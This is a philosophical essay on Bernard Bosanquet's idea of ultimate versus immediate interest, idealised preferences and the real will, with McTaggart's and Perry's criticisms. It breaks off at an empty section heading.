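# Ultimate and immediate interest: idealised and reflectively endorsed preferences as a standard of value

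## What a person likes now and what they would value on reflection

People often like or want things they would reject on reflection. Many philosophers have concluded that present likings cannot settle what is good for a person, and have looked instead to idealised preferences, which are roughly what the person would want with better information and fewer conflicts among the things they care about. The British philosopher Bernard Bosanquet (1848–1923) argued for a related idea, which he called ultimate interest, well before most of the theories that philosophers now discuss.

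In a 1912 lecture, *Individuality as the Logical Criterion of Value*, Bosanquet remarks that one can sometimes tell a man that he is not really enjoying himself, and that the man may admit it and change his conduct, with satisfactory results. Bosanquet gives no setting, so suppose the man is three hours into a party and has just turned down a lift home. A friend tells him that he is not really enjoying himself. The man thinks about it, agrees, and leaves.

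His admission has two possible readings. He may have mistaken noise and excitement for enjoyment when he was enjoying himself little. Hardly anyone would deny that people make such mistakes. Or he may have liked the party somewhat, but stopped liking it once he compared it with the other things he cares about. This second reading is more contentious, but Bosanquet needs it because his thesis concerns what is worth caring about as well as errors in reporting one's feelings.

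Suppose a man likes something at eleven o'clock but later, on reflection, prefers something else. Does what he liked at eleven settle what has value for him? If it doesn't, why should his considered preference overrule it? Coming later isn't enough, because he might simply have been tired when he reconsidered.

### Liking, desire and preference

A liking is a favourable response to something that a person is experiencing or has in view, whereas a desire can be for something absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, finds the thought of tea pleasant, keeps thinking about it, and judges that tea would be a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies makes her state a desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is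 likely to bring it about. On other theories, it is to be disposed to take pleasure in the thing's seeming to be so, or for the thing to appear good to one.

How information could correct a desire depends on what a desire is. If it is a disposition to act, new information can easily redirect it towards different means, but it is harder to see how information could show the desire itself to be mistaken. If a desire is an appearance of goodness, it can mislead, much as a straight stick looks bent in water. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) also cites the psychologist Kent Berridge, who argues that wanting can occur without liking and that this matters for understanding addiction.

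Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), treat a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, in the form "A prefers X to Y", which logicians write X ≻ Y. The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes the stronger claim that preferences in economics are total evaluations, or judgements that one thing is better than another all things considered. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) rejects this account and argues that economics does not need an explicit definition of that kind. The dispute affects how to describe the man at the party. If preferring to stay means judging it better all things considered, he had already reached a verdict and then revised it. If it means only that he leaned towards staying, his friend's remark may have prompted his first real judgement on the matter.

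An actual preference is what a person prefers with their present information and faults of reasoning. An idealised preference is what they would prefer after a stated correction, and idealisation is that correction. The philosopher Richard Arneson, whom Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff quote, specifies idealised preferences as those a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, thinking clearly and making no errors of reasoning.

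Both kinds of preference can hold of one person at one time. Write ≻ₐ for the man's actual ranking and ≻ᵢ for his idealised ranking. Before his friend speaks, it may be true that

stay ≻ₐ leave, and leave ≻ᵢ stay.

The man is not being inconsistent, because the logic of preference forbids someone to prefer each of two options to the other within a single ranking, and he has two rankings. The idealised one is a fact about what he would prefer under certain conditions, whether or not he ever meets them, which makes it hard to observe. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff note that there seems to be no easy way to work out a person's ideally considered preferences from their actual preferences and circumstances.

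Subjectivism about well-being is the view that things are good for a person because that person has a suitable favourable attitude to them. A subjectivist and an objectivist can agree that friendship, which almost everyone wants, is good for people. But the subjectivist thinks it is good for them because they want it, while an objectivist thinks that at least some things would be good for us even if we didn't want them. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) reserves one sense of "subjectivism" for theories on which individuals themselves decide what makes their lives go well. Only life satisfaction theories, which the essay equates with theories about desires for one's life as a whole, are subjectivist in that sense. The broader sense is more useful here because it covers theories that appeal to what a person would want as well as to what they do want.

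### Three questions

Philosophers have used idealised preferences to determine what is good for a person, what is valuable at all, and whose values other people should serve. An account that works well for one of these questions could work badly for the others.

Being good for someone is different from being good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates this with a painting by Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Similarly, giving money to a charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is a separate question. In 1903, G. E. Moore argued that the phrase "good for me" is confused, because when I call my pleasure good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure is good or that my having it is good. The usual reply is that Moore assumed what he had to show, that plain "good" suffices for every evaluative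 judgement.

Robert Adams, whom Heathwood quotes, describes a person who makes a great sacrifice to tell the truth, for nobody's benefit, out of love of truthfulness. If she would make the same choice with full information and a clear head, her idealised preference may be decent evidence of what is worth doing, but it is poor evidence of what is good for her. A theorist of well-being who doesn't want to count the choice as good for her has to exclude some preferences. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick did so by counting only what a man desires for himself. But that also excludes parents' hopes for their children, and devoted parents do seem to benefit when those hopes come true. Someone asking what is valuable at all doesn't need to exclude any preferences on these grounds.

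Knowing what is good for someone doesn't settle what others should do about it. The man's friend may be right about the party and still have no right to drive him home against his will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being points out that one can consistently hold a highly elitist view of the good life and accept a strict ban on paternalism. The same is true of theories that defer to people's wants. The economist John Harsanyi held that the ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for an individual can only be their own wants and preferences. A planner who accepts this still needs a reason to promote that individual's good and a way to weigh it against everybody else's.

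Bosanquet is often bold about value, but he is cautious here. In the 1912 lecture, he writes that when a particular person's action matters to us, we must either argue from that person's own principles and accepted scale of values or leave the matter alone.

### Bosanquet and British idealism

Bosanquet studied at Balliol College, Oxford, where the philosopher T. H. Green was his main influence. He taught at University College until 1881, then moved to London to write, lecture to adult classes and work for the Charity Organisation Society, a body concerned with poor relief. According to Sweet, in *The Collected Works of Bernard Bosanquet*, Bosanquet thought effective social work required entering into the minds and habits of the people it was meant to help. His main political work, *The Philosophical Theory of the State*, appeared in 1899. The lecture with the reluctant reveller is one of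 the Gifford Lectures he gave at Edinburgh in 1911 and 1912. An obituary called him the central figure of British philosophy for an entire generation, but Sweet writes that within fifty years he was virtually unknown among English-speaking philosophers.

British idealism developed in opposition to the empiricism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Alexander Bain. Bosanquet thought the empiricists treated thought as a set of disconnected sensations joined by habit. He held that we understand a thing only through its relations to the rest of some system. If a liking is part of an organised mind, we can ask how it fits with the rest of that mind, whereas an isolated liking could be checked against little except other isolated likings. A friend can sometimes see that a liking doesn't fit sooner than the person who has it.

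Bosanquet drew a measure of value from the same premise. He called a thing an individual to the extent that it is a comprehensive and self-consistent whole, so individuality comes in degrees, and value increases with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Bosanquet* (1997) contrasts this with utilitarian accounts, on which value depends on what people desire. Bosanquet is therefore not a subjectivist, although he accepts that there could be no value without feeling. He also does not wholly separate what is good for a person from what is good. He argues that an object's value for a mind lies in its power to satisfy that mind, and that this power depends on how complete and coherent the object is. The argument ultimately leads to the universe as a single perfect whole, which idealists called the Absolute. Bosanquet saw no principled place to stop before that conclusion, but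 one can probably accept much of what he writes about enjoyment without going that far.

Bosanquet distinguishes between immediate and ultimate interest, using "interest" to mean caring about something rather than having a stake in it. An immediate interest is what a person likes or cares about at a given moment, before any criticism. The ultimate interest is what would, on consideration, fully occupy the person's capacity to care. He thinks his opponents confuse the two when they treat the fact that someone likes a thing as settling its value.

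### The parts of the standard

Any standard that corrects people's attitudes and then defers to the result needs five things.

1. A starting attitude. The theorist has to decide which attitudes to count. Heathwood imagines a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. She cancels her trip, the snow falls anyway, and it does her no good. For this reason desire theorists usually start from what people want for its own sake.

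2. A correction. Another of Heathwood's characters longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He lacks a fact, and full-information accounts of a person's good supply it. The man at the party need not lack any fact of that kind; what helps him is attention and comparison. One can also correct a set of preferences by discarding some of them, which economists and philosophers call laundering, instead of asking what they would become under better conditions.

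3. A verdict. This might be what the corrected person would want for themselves in their corrected condition. Alternatively it might be what they would want their actual, uncorrected self to have, in which case the corrected person serves as an ideal advisor.

4. A reason to obey the verdict. The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that whatever is good for a person must connect with something they would find compelling or attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. That is a good reason to begin from the person's own attitudes. It does less to explain why a man who still likes the party should defer to a version of himself who doesn't.

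5. A use. The man may apply the standard to his own evening, his friend may apply it in giving advice, and a government may apply it to millions of people whose corrected preferences conflict.

Bosanquet observes in a note to his lecture that Sidgwick's definition of a man's good requires a critical readjustment of the man's actual feelings. Heathwood finds in the same part of Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* what may be the first thorough discussion of the desire theory. It includes the proposal to count what a person would desire if they could forecast perfectly what having it would be like, which Sidgwick did not adopt in the end.

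Bosanquet and the later writers agree that what a person likes at a given moment does not settle what has worth, and that reflection can correct it. Bosanquet thinks a person finds through reflection where full satisfaction lies, whereas most later writers think a thing is good for a person because they would prefer it after reflection.

The two views differ when the man reflects as carefully as anyone could ask and still prefers the party. On the later view, staying is then good for him, and there is no further fact he could have missed. Bosanquet can reply that the man has looked for satisfaction in the wrong place. To defend that reply, he needs an account of full satisfaction that does not simply equate it with whatever the man ends up preferring.

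## Bosanquet's argument that immediate liking is not the final measure

Bosanquet sets out his account of full satisfaction in *Individuality as the Logical Criterion of Value*, the eighth lecture of *The Principle of Individuality and Value* (1912). He does so while attacking the view, popular among philosophers of his time, that nobody can argue for or against a judgement about what is ultimately worth having.

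He quotes three versions of it. John Stuart Mill wrote that questions of ultimate ends cannot be proved directly, because proving a thing good means showing that it leads to something we already admit to be good. The Scottish philosopher Andrew Seth Pringle-Pattison wrote that every idealistic theory of the world starts from a judgement of value that has no logical support. The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart wrote in 1908 that we must either accept an ultimate judgement of value or leave it alone. Mill was an empiricist, while the other two were idealists like Bosanquet, although they gave separate persons a more important place in reality than he did.

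The doctrine's appeal is easy to see. If someone asks a woman why she goes running, she may say that it keeps her healthy. If they ask why she wants to be healthy, she may say that she enjoys life more that way. Eventually she will name something she wants for no further reason, and someone who doesn't want it seems to have nothing left to say to her. Similarly, if the man at the party says he just likes being there, his friend can remind him when the last train leaves but apparently can't tell him that he is wrong to like it.

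### The argument in steps

Bosanquet's reply runs roughly as follows.

1. People have to treat their present judgement of value as correct until they see a reason to revise it. But this is true of every judgement, so it doesn't put value beyond argument.
2. People can't argue about what is worth caring about unless they have already cared about something.
3. That first experience of caring is only where thinking about value starts. It doesn't show what would satisfy a person most fully.
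4. No liking is purely immediate, because the rest of a person's life and their reflection on it have already affected what they like.
5. Experience and argument can change what people enjoy as well as what they judge to be worth having.
6. An object's power to satisfy a mind depends on how comprehensive the object is and how free it is from contradiction.
7. An object's value for a mind is its power to satisfy that mind.
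8. People can therefore argue about ultimate value by arguing about comprehensiveness and consistency.
9. A person is only part of a larger whole, so the final measure of value is the universe as a whole.

Someone could accept the first five claims and still think that value depends only on people's mature likings. Bosanquet goes beyond that view in his two claims about satisfaction.

### What Bosanquet concedes

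Bosanquet agrees that everyone must treat himself as infallible at any given moment. Even someone who suspends judgement has judged that the occasion calls for it, and each judgement stands until a later one gives him grounds to drop it. But the same is true of a woman who believes that the last train leaves at midnight, and nobody concludes that the timetable is a matter of taste. Bosanquet suspects that people who say there is no disputing about tastes have noticed how hard it is to remodel a mind. He thinks this is equally hard when the mind holds a mistaken theory.

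Bosanquet makes a larger concession when he grants that value requires feeling. An opponent may say that to value a thing is to desire it or find it pleasant, and that reasoning can report such a fact but can't create one. On this view, argument can only tell me what follows from what I already care about. Bosanquet calls the claim that value requires feeling a dangerous half-truth, and compares it with saying that there could be no truth without knowledge and no beauty without an aesthetic sense. Even if both of those are true, we don't find out whether a theorem is true by asking how sure of it someone feels. Value can likewise depend on feeling for its existence without being measured by it.

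Bosanquet adds that feeling, in turn, could not exist without values. He thinks an experience feels enlivening because the person's being really has become fuller, and deadening because it has become less full. This ambitious theory of pleasure faces obvious counterexamples. A drug can make a man feel wonderfully alive while he loses his job and his friends. Bosanquet allows that some intense feelings are probably illusory, but he then needs a way to identify them that doesn't rely on how they feel. However, he doesn't need this theory to answer his opponent. He only needs to distinguish what value requires from what measures it.

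### The immediate and the ultimate

Bosanquet mainly accuses his opponents of confusing the immediate interest with the ultimate one. We need some experience of caring before we can ask what deserves more care, just as we need to take something to be real before we can do metaphysics. But nobody thinks the first thing a baby takes to be real is the most fundamental thing there is. Bosanquet compares the first experience of caring with the starting point of Hegel's logic, the idea of mere being, which is about the least one can think of anything. He places the ultimate interest at the opposite end of experience.

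McTaggart (1912) reviewed the book in *Critical Notices*, in the journal *Mind*. He agreed that confusing the immediate with the ultimate would be fatal, but he didn't believe that the philosophers Bosanquet was criticising had done it. These philosophers held that every judgement either is ultimate or rests on one that is. Since they also took the idea of good to be simple and unanalysable, they concluded that all ethical judgements rest on ultimate judgements about what is good.

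McTaggart seems to be right about this. He calls a judgement ultimate if no further judgement supports it, and someone might reach such a judgement only after forty years of reflection. Bosanquet calls an interest ultimate if it would satisfy a person most fully. One can hold that chains of reasons stop somewhere without thinking that they stop at whatever a person happens to like first. The charge of confusion applies to the man at the party if he says that he likes it and that is the end of the matter, but not to McTaggart.

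But McTaggart's own view has a difficulty. He compares goodness with sourness, and says that anyone who has the idea of either quality can judge everything by it. In *The Definition of Value*, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry criticises G. E. Moore's similar comparison of goodness with yellow. He points out that people easily understand words for simple qualities and seldom disagree seriously about which things have them. They disagree about goodness all the time, which suggests that goodness isn't simple. If it isn't, there may be more to argue about than McTaggart allows.

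Bosanquet has another argument, which doesn't assume that anyone is confused. He says that no experience is purely immediate, because immediacy is a form that any content can take. Someone who has become fluent in French through years of lessons understands a French sentence at once, without any feeling of working it out. Similarly, the pleasure someone takes in a Bach fugue or a glass of bitter beer can be immediate and still depend heavily on what they have heard, drunk and thought before. So when a critic questions such a pleasure, thought has already helped to shape it.

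Bosanquet thinks teaching and criticism affect enjoyment more readily than almost anything else. He agrees with the Greeks that education is essentially learning to like and dislike the right things, and he blames much bad education on neglect of this. He allows that it may be harder to argue people out of a simple pleasure, but he is sure that it is often possible. He draws his evidence from everyday experience, and most people could add examples of their own, such as coming to enjoy a poem only after someone explained it to them.

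But advertising and flattery also change what people enjoy. If a friend persuades the man that he isn't enjoying the party, this shows that talk can alter his liking, not that the altered liking is more accurate. Bosanquet partly anticipates this. He says he need not show that argument can change anyone's feelings, only that feelings of value are subject to a standard beyond them. This makes his position less vulnerable to objections from psychology, but it now depends entirely on the standard, which must distinguish a lesson from a sales pitch even when both are equally effective at changing what people enjoy.

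### Comprehensiveness and consistency

Bosanquet's standard is "positive non-contradiction, developed through comprehensiveness and consistency". He takes the principle behind it from Plato and Aristotle. He thinks that an object more at one with itself and with everything else gives the mind a more lasting and coherent satisfaction, and that the mind realises itself more completely in such an object.

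Bosanquet's standard needs both consistency and range. A man who cares only about jigsaw puzzles has consistent desires because he has so few, while a man who wants to do everything has a wide range of desires that constantly conflict. Bosanquet prefers to resolve a conflict by including both sides of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this process as readjusting terms or introducing new distinctions so that both conflicting elements find a place in the result. Suppose a woman wants to play the violin in the evenings and also wants to spend them with her children. She could sell the violin, but teaching the children to play would remove the conflict without giving up either interest, and her evenings would contain more than before.

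One might object that her two desires never contradicted each other. Contradictory statements can't both be true, but it can be true both that she wants to play and that she wants to be with her children. McTaggart makes this complaint about another passage in the book, where Bosanquet says that conscious beings feel contradiction. He replies that all contradictions may be conflicts, but not all conflicts are contradictions. The distinction matters because someone who believes a contradiction must have made a mistake, whereas someone with conflicting desires may simply lack the time to satisfy both. Bosanquet can still say that conflicts make people less satisfied, but that is a claim about what people are like, and it doesn't follow from logic alone.

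The claim is plausible in many cases. The man at the party may enjoy himself only until he remembers his exam in the morning, because his enjoyment depends on forgetting something he cares about. An enjoyment that already fits with his other concerns doesn't have this weakness. But narrow satisfactions can also last. The jigsaw enthusiast may be content for fifty years, and Bosanquet would have to say that his contentment engages too little of him. Bosanquet may be right, but how long the contentment lasts is no evidence that he is.

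Bosanquet also thought that the cycle of desire and satiety matters more to sensory pleasures than to the enjoyment of art. McTaggart saw no basis for the distinction. One can want a hot bath beforehand and tire of it if it goes on too long, and the same is true of a visit to a picture gallery. The pleasure does not consist in the passage from desire to satiety in either case.

Bosanquet and McTaggart had disagreed about pleasure and value before. In *Studies in Hegelian Cosmology*, McTaggart (1901) denied that being supremely real makes something supremely good. Bosanquet (1903) took issue with him in *Hedonism Among Idealists (I.)*, published in *Mind*. Bosanquet thought that desire has a logic of its own, in that desires modify one another and their satisfactions do not simply add up.

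Suppose a man enjoys whisky and also enjoys driving along country lanes. He would be foolish to estimate the value of an evening with both by adding the value of each. Writing V for value, A for the whisky and B for the drive, we could put it like this:

V(A and B) = V(A) + V(B) + I(A, B),

where I is the difference that combining them makes, which here is large and negative. Someone who thinks that values add up can accept this formula, provided they are allowed the extra term. Bosanquet's view in the 1912 lecture is more radical. He denies that the parts have any value of their own to enter into the sum, because what each is worth depends on the whole it belongs to. He cites Moore's principle of organic wholes, on which the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, but Moore's principle doesn't by itself imply that the parts are worthless alone. Bosanquet offers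 an arithmetical comparison of his own. If a thing is worth two as you see it now but ten when you see it properly, you can't say that it is worth twelve.

Bosanquet concludes that objects have as much satisfactoriness as they have reality, and adds in passing that "we identify" satisfactoriness with value. McTaggart asks how he would defend this against Kant, who thought other things besides satisfaction have value, or against Bentham, who thought only pleasure does. Bosanquet gives no argument, and McTaggart doesn't see what argument he could give. Bosanquet could only assert that satisfaction and nothing else is value, which would be the kind of unsupported ultimate judgement he claims to do without.

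Bosanquet's theory of knowledge offers a possible answer. He rejects the view that every belief rests on a foundation that itself rests on nothing. In his logic, we test a judgement by considering the system it belongs to and asking how unintelligible that part of the world would become if we denied the judgement. He could try to support his identification of value with satisfaction in the same way, by its fit with our other beliefs about such things as art, friendship and education. But he would then have to show that denying it makes those beliefs much less intelligible, and the lecture doesn't show this. Kant's moral philosophy has its problems, but it isn't obviously unintelligible in this way, so McTaggart has the stronger case on this point.

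The loss is smaller than it may look, because people who already agree that satisfaction matters can still use Bosanquet's argument to work out what would satisfy them. Most people accept that satisfaction matters when they plan a career or a holiday.

In his first lecture, Bosanquet proposes as his standard what people recognise as valuable when their lives are fullest. McTaggart remarks that this would work as a standard of value only if we had another standard for telling when our lives are fullest. The eighth lecture supplies one, since a fuller life is presumably more comprehensive and more consistent. But Bosanquet doesn't explain how to weigh the two against each other. A life is clearly fuller than another if it is better in one of these respects and at least as good in the other. If one life is more comprehensive but the other is more consistent, the standard doesn't settle which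 is fuller. The lives of a single-minded chess player and a doctor with four children, a garden and committee work may well be such a case, and people often want advice about choices of that kind.

In one objection, McTaggart imagines someone replacing the tower of Salisbury Cathedral with a gasometer, one of the huge cylindrical tanks in which towns used to store gas. The new building would be much less beautiful, and there would be less good in the world. But McTaggart can't see that the building would be any less of a unity, or more self-contradictory, or less real. If he is right, value can fall while unity stays the same, so unity isn't the measure of value.

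Bosanquet could point to his definition of a "world" as a system in which each member contributes to the unity of the whole through the features that distinguish it. A gasometer's distinguishing feature is that it holds gas, which does nothing for a cathedral. But this answer assumes we already know what the building is for. At a gasworks, the gasometer would be essential and a spire would be out of place, so a well-designed gasworks could apparently be as unified as a cathedral. Perhaps Bosanquet would reply that the cathedral unifies more, but he would then have to explain what it unifies more of, without simply answering "what is valuable".

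Perry finds the same weakness in attempts to define value as harmony or mutual dependence. Their defenders usually choose examples, such as a living body or a community, in which the whole or its members are good for some other reason. Perry thinks the purest example of mutual dependence would be something like a system of masses held together by gravity. He doubts that anyone would call such a system valuable if no mind were there to contemplate it or want anything from it. He thinks value has to do with interest, by which he means all the attitudes in which creatures are for or against things. He leaves room for the view that only some satisfactions of interest count, which is close to what remains of Bosanquet's position if coherence is a test of people's interests and not of buildings.

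In his gasometer example, McTaggart grants that the altered cathedral would probably be less in harmony with the desires of most people who see it. So the example leaves open the possibility that an ugly building is bad partly because it fits badly with what people care about, even if its parts fit together perfectly well.

It is unclear whether Bosanquet ever answered the gasometer example. In *The Value and Destiny of the Individual*, Bosanquet (1913) presented his second series of lectures as a continuation and application of the argument in the first. In 1917–18 he debated the status of finite individuals with Pringle-Pattison and others, but that debate concerned whether persons are independent realities, and settling it either way would not by itself explain why the tower is better than the gasometer.

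### People who do not care for fine things

Bosanquet considers another objection to his own view. Most people take no interest in large parts of the best art, science and philosophy. Everything has somebody who is indifferent to it, and if everybody were that indifferent to everything, the word "value" would have no meaning. So value seems to depend on the feelings of particular people, however perfect the neglected object may be.

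Bosanquet first answers that no finite mind could be indifferent to everything. A mind belongs to a world, and he thinks it can't be involved in that world without taking an interest in some of it. He attributes the indifference we actually find to limited powers. People have only so much attention, and their existing interests may not combine easily with new ones, just as someone's theoretical principles may prevent him from making sense of a subject that is open to him. Bosanquet borrows a joke from Oliver Wendell Holmes that in principle every man loves every woman. Individual men may plead that they haven't met her, have some special reason to dislike her, or have already given away what affection they had.

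Someone may know a fine thing well and still not care for it. Bosanquet's explanation is that the thing can't form a whole in its own right with the interests that already occupy that person. He may attend to it for some other reason, as a man may learn a subject he finds repulsive in order to pass an exam. But Bosanquet says nobody would offer his own indifference as an argument against the value of a scientific discovery.

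That last remark is true, but it doesn't settle what is good for any one person. I can admit that a theorem in topology is a great achievement and still deny that studying it would do me any good. Bosanquet's appeal to existing interests even seems to support my denial. If my other concerns leave no room for topology, forcing it in would make my life less coherent, and by his own standard it might be better for me to leave it alone. He can reply that a larger mind would have had room for it, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide what to do with the mind he has.

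His answer is also hard to test. If people come to love a great work, that supports his theory, but if they don't, he blames their limitations. He is fairly candid about this, saying that the positive argument shows no sign of failing but that the negative evidence can support it only in part. For stronger evidence, he would need to find that most people come to care about great works once they have the time, the teaching and the freedom from other preoccupations. That would be evidence about satisfaction, though a critic could still ask whether it was evidence about value.

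### From the person to the universe

In the second half of the lecture, Bosanquet argues against the view that only conscious states have value and that the value of the universe is their sum. He agrees that everything valuable lies somewhere within conscious experience. But he holds that we cannot work out its value by examining one state at a time, because a state of mind refers to things outside itself.

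The truth of a thought depends on its place in a larger structure of experience, so nobody could discover it by inspecting the thinker's state of mind at that moment. Sidgwick had argued that, strictly speaking, we should ignore such outside relations when we choose between states of consciousness. Bosanquet replies that ignoring them makes us lose sight of what we valued. Someone who values knowing that her husband loves her would not be content with the same feeling of certainty if he didn't love her.

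Bosanquet then moves from states to persons, arguing that to value a state as part of someone's life, we have to consider the life. He sees no reason to stop at the individual. Sidgwick had asked why an egoist who denies his unity with other people should assume his unity with his own past and future. Bosanquet reverses the question and asks how someone who accepts his unity with himself at other times can deny his unity with other people, and eventually with the universe.

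Bosanquet's intermediate case is the state, by which he means the whole living society, not just its government. He describes its experience as that of one mind in a number of bodies, an idea behind his theory of the real will. A loyal servant of a scholar shares in the value of the scholar's work, and the so-called higher minds in turn owe some of their courage and self-denial to the lower. He finds a version of this principle in what Plato and Aristotle said about slaves, but adds that it does not excuse "the special incidents of slavery". The example is uncomfortable because, if a servant's value comes partly from the master's achievements, we need to know what protects a servant whose master achieves nothing.

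The universe stands at the end of the series. Bosanquet says that, strictly speaking, we value everything else by it rather than valuing it. McTaggart found this perplexing, since Bosanquet also says that the universe has value, and to recognise a thing's value is to value it. Bosanquet might compare the universe with the metal bar that once defined the metre, which had a length although nobody could check it against anything more authoritative. But the comparison also shows what troubled McTaggart. If the universe is the standard, we can't coherently ask whether it is any good, and people who have seen much suffering do ask. Elsewhere in the review, he argues that if evil is real and the whole determines its parts, the whole must be at least partly evil. He doesn't see why we should then call it perfection.

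Perry also objects that if a thing were valuable merely because it reflected the character of the universe, its value would depend on what the universe happened to be like. Crime and undeserved suffering might reflect the character of a world of chance better than justice does. One can avoid this result only by assuming that the universe is good or fulfils some purpose, but then that assumption, rather than the appeal to wholeness, explains the thing's value.

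The step from one person to everybody is also weaker than Bosanquet suggests. McTaggart says that Bosanquet confuses being distinct with being isolated. No person is isolated, but two people can depend on each other in countless ways and still be two people. McTaggart thinks love is our highest experience, and that what matters most in it is that this particular person loves that one. Bosanquet also asks where to draw the line, and the ordinary answer is that unity comes in degrees. My plans for next year and my memories of last year connect with my present concerns far more closely than a stranger's do. Bosanquet can't easily object to this answer, because he treats individuality itself as a matter of degree.

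Much of the argument still holds if "the whole" means only the whole of one person's concerns. Likings still depend on the rest of a life, so a friend can still criticise them by pointing to something the person has forgotten or to two aims that conflict. Comprehensiveness and consistency are still reasonable, if incomplete, things to look for in a life. But Bosanquet has to give up several conclusions. He can no longer tell the man who is indifferent to great art that he is missing something, unless it would answer to something the man already cares about. He also can't assume that what satisfies one person is good in general, or that two people who reflect for long enough will end up wanting compatible things. A cheerful swindler might have friends, hobbies and a marriage that all fit his swindling very well. To say that he has gone wrong, Bosanquet needs either the larger wholes to which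 the swindler and his victims both belong, or an objection to swindling that doesn't depend on coherence.

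## From the momentary will to the real will

Bosanquet had tried to deal with people like the cheerful swindler thirteen years before his lecture, in *The Philosophical Theory of the State* (1899). He argued that people cannot make their own wants fully consistent without also harmonising them with what other people want. If he is right, the swindler's life seems coherent only because we have not considered his victims.

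The book is mainly about a puzzle in politics. The citizens of a free country supposedly govern themselves, yet the law makes each of them do things he would rather not, such as paying taxes. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that a citizen who obeys the law is following the general will, which aims at the common good and is in some sense the citizen's own will. He notoriously added that a community that compels someone to obey the general will forces him to be free. Bosanquet thought this could make sense if a person's will goes beyond what he is aware of willing. He distinguished a person's actual will, which is what he wills at a given moment, from his real will, which is what his wants would amount to if they were corrected against one another.

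Bosanquet admits that the contrast may seem meaningless. How can something be my will if I don't know about it or am averse to it? He replies that people often mean something important without knowing what they mean, and that they seldom demand what would satisfy them if they got it.

Bosanquet's most striking example is a man who signs a contract to become a slave. No civilised government will enforce the contract. Bosanquet borrows Mill's reason, that it is human nature to exercise a will, so a decision to give up that capacity contradicts itself. He concludes that the man does not really will his own slavery. But a judge can refuse to enforce the contract without denying that the man meant it. The man might have thought about it for months and signed because the buyer had promised to pay for his daughter's operation. The example shows that one act of will can destroy the conditions for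 all later ones, which is a good reason for courts to distrust it, but it doesn't show that there was no act of will.

### How the correction works

Bosanquet thinks our ordinary wants are full of milder contradictions. If we look back over what we have willed in a month or a year, we find that no single object contained everything we wanted. Even the life we would like to live, and on average do live, is never wholly in our minds when we make a decision. He proposes a correction in three stages.

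1. Correct what a person wants at one moment by what they want at all other moments.
2. Harmonise the result with what other people want, after correcting their wants in the same way.
3. Go on adjusting until the result would suit a life with no contradictions in it.

Suppose a woman wants to take a job in Lisbon, but at other times has wanted to keep her house in Leeds and to stay out of debt. She can manage any two of these but not all three. When she considers them together, she can see that she must give one up, which she may have missed while thinking only about Lisbon. She can't yet see which one. Bosanquet says that every detail of the corrected will would be "a necessary inference" from the wishes and resolutions we already have. That seems too strong, because giving up any one of the three wants would make the other two consistent. She also has to decide which of them matters least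 to her.

The second stage is harder. The woman's father wants her to stay nearby, partly because he thinks that she would like to. His wants need correcting too, and one of the things that would correct them is what she wants. Write d for everything the daughter wants at different times and f for everything her father wants. Their corrected wills, D and F, then depend on each other:

D = H(d, F) and F = H(f, D),

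where H is the process of harmonising. Like other pairs of equations with two unknowns, these may have one solution, several or none. If each of them mainly wants whatever would make the other happy, her going and her staying would both do. Bosanquet gives no reason to expect a single solution.

He admits that once much of the correction had been made, our own will would come back to us "in a shape in which we should not know it again", and that the will to a life with no contradictions at all would seem quite remote from anything we know.

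Bosanquet thinks this correction happens through history, mostly by trial and error and occasionally through the insight of a great mind, rather than in any one person's head. He calls a community's habits and institutions "the standing interpretation of all the private wills which compose it". The law of contract, for instance, may express what people want from promises better than any of them could. Bosanquet grants that every set of institutions is incomplete, but he thinks it is much more complete than what one person has in mind at a given moment. Institutions play no such part in most later accounts of idealised preferences.

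Institutions may not interpret people's wills so faithfully. Sweet, in *Liberalism, Bosanquet and the Theory of the State*, reports the objection that states are products of force and historical accident, and that Bosanquet's analysis leaves this out. A law may have survived because it suited the landowners, in which case it is a fairly good guide to what they wanted but a poor guide to what their tenants would want on reflection.

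### Wants and observations

Bosanquet compares the will with knowledge to explain how a person's will can improve and still be their own. A casual observation may end up as part of a great scientific theory, but only after people have added to it and removed parts of it. Suppose a child sees a cork float and a brick sink, and concludes that heavy things sink. Then she sees a huge log floating down a river. She eventually learns that whether something floats depends on its density rather than its weight alone, which also explains why steel ships float. The theory keeps something of what she first noticed, though she might not have recognised her observation in it at the time.

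The comparison makes it less alarming that the real will looks strange, since nobody rejects a theory for looking different from the observations behind it. But the child's conclusion could be wrong because it was about something outside her, and it is less obvious what a want could be wrong about. Bosanquet answers that a want aims at satisfaction, and "what we will is not always what would satisfy our want". A man who expects a promotion to make him content, and finds that it doesn't, has learned something much as the child did from the log. This explains how a want can be mistaken when it disappoints the person who has it, but not how a swindler's want could be mistaken if he gets exactly what he wanted and enjoys it.

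Bosanquet's main example is an impulse of sexual passion. He says that such impulses pass and leave a man empty, but that they also imply a need for union with something beyond himself. In a happy family, this need loses its lawlessness and gains a whole world of affections and interests. One can make a life out of family affection, he says, but not out of the original impulse. He sees a similar difference between wanting to earn a living and having a great intellectual profession, and between doing a job mechanically and doing it conscientiously.

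Bosanquet thinks everyone recognises this at once. But he is comparing passion at its emptiest with the family at its best, and some people who have thought about it carefully don't want a family at all. The example is more useful for showing what he means by correction. The man's first want changes into something that can last, rather than simply losing to a stronger want. A critic may then ask whether it is still the same want.

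### John Jones

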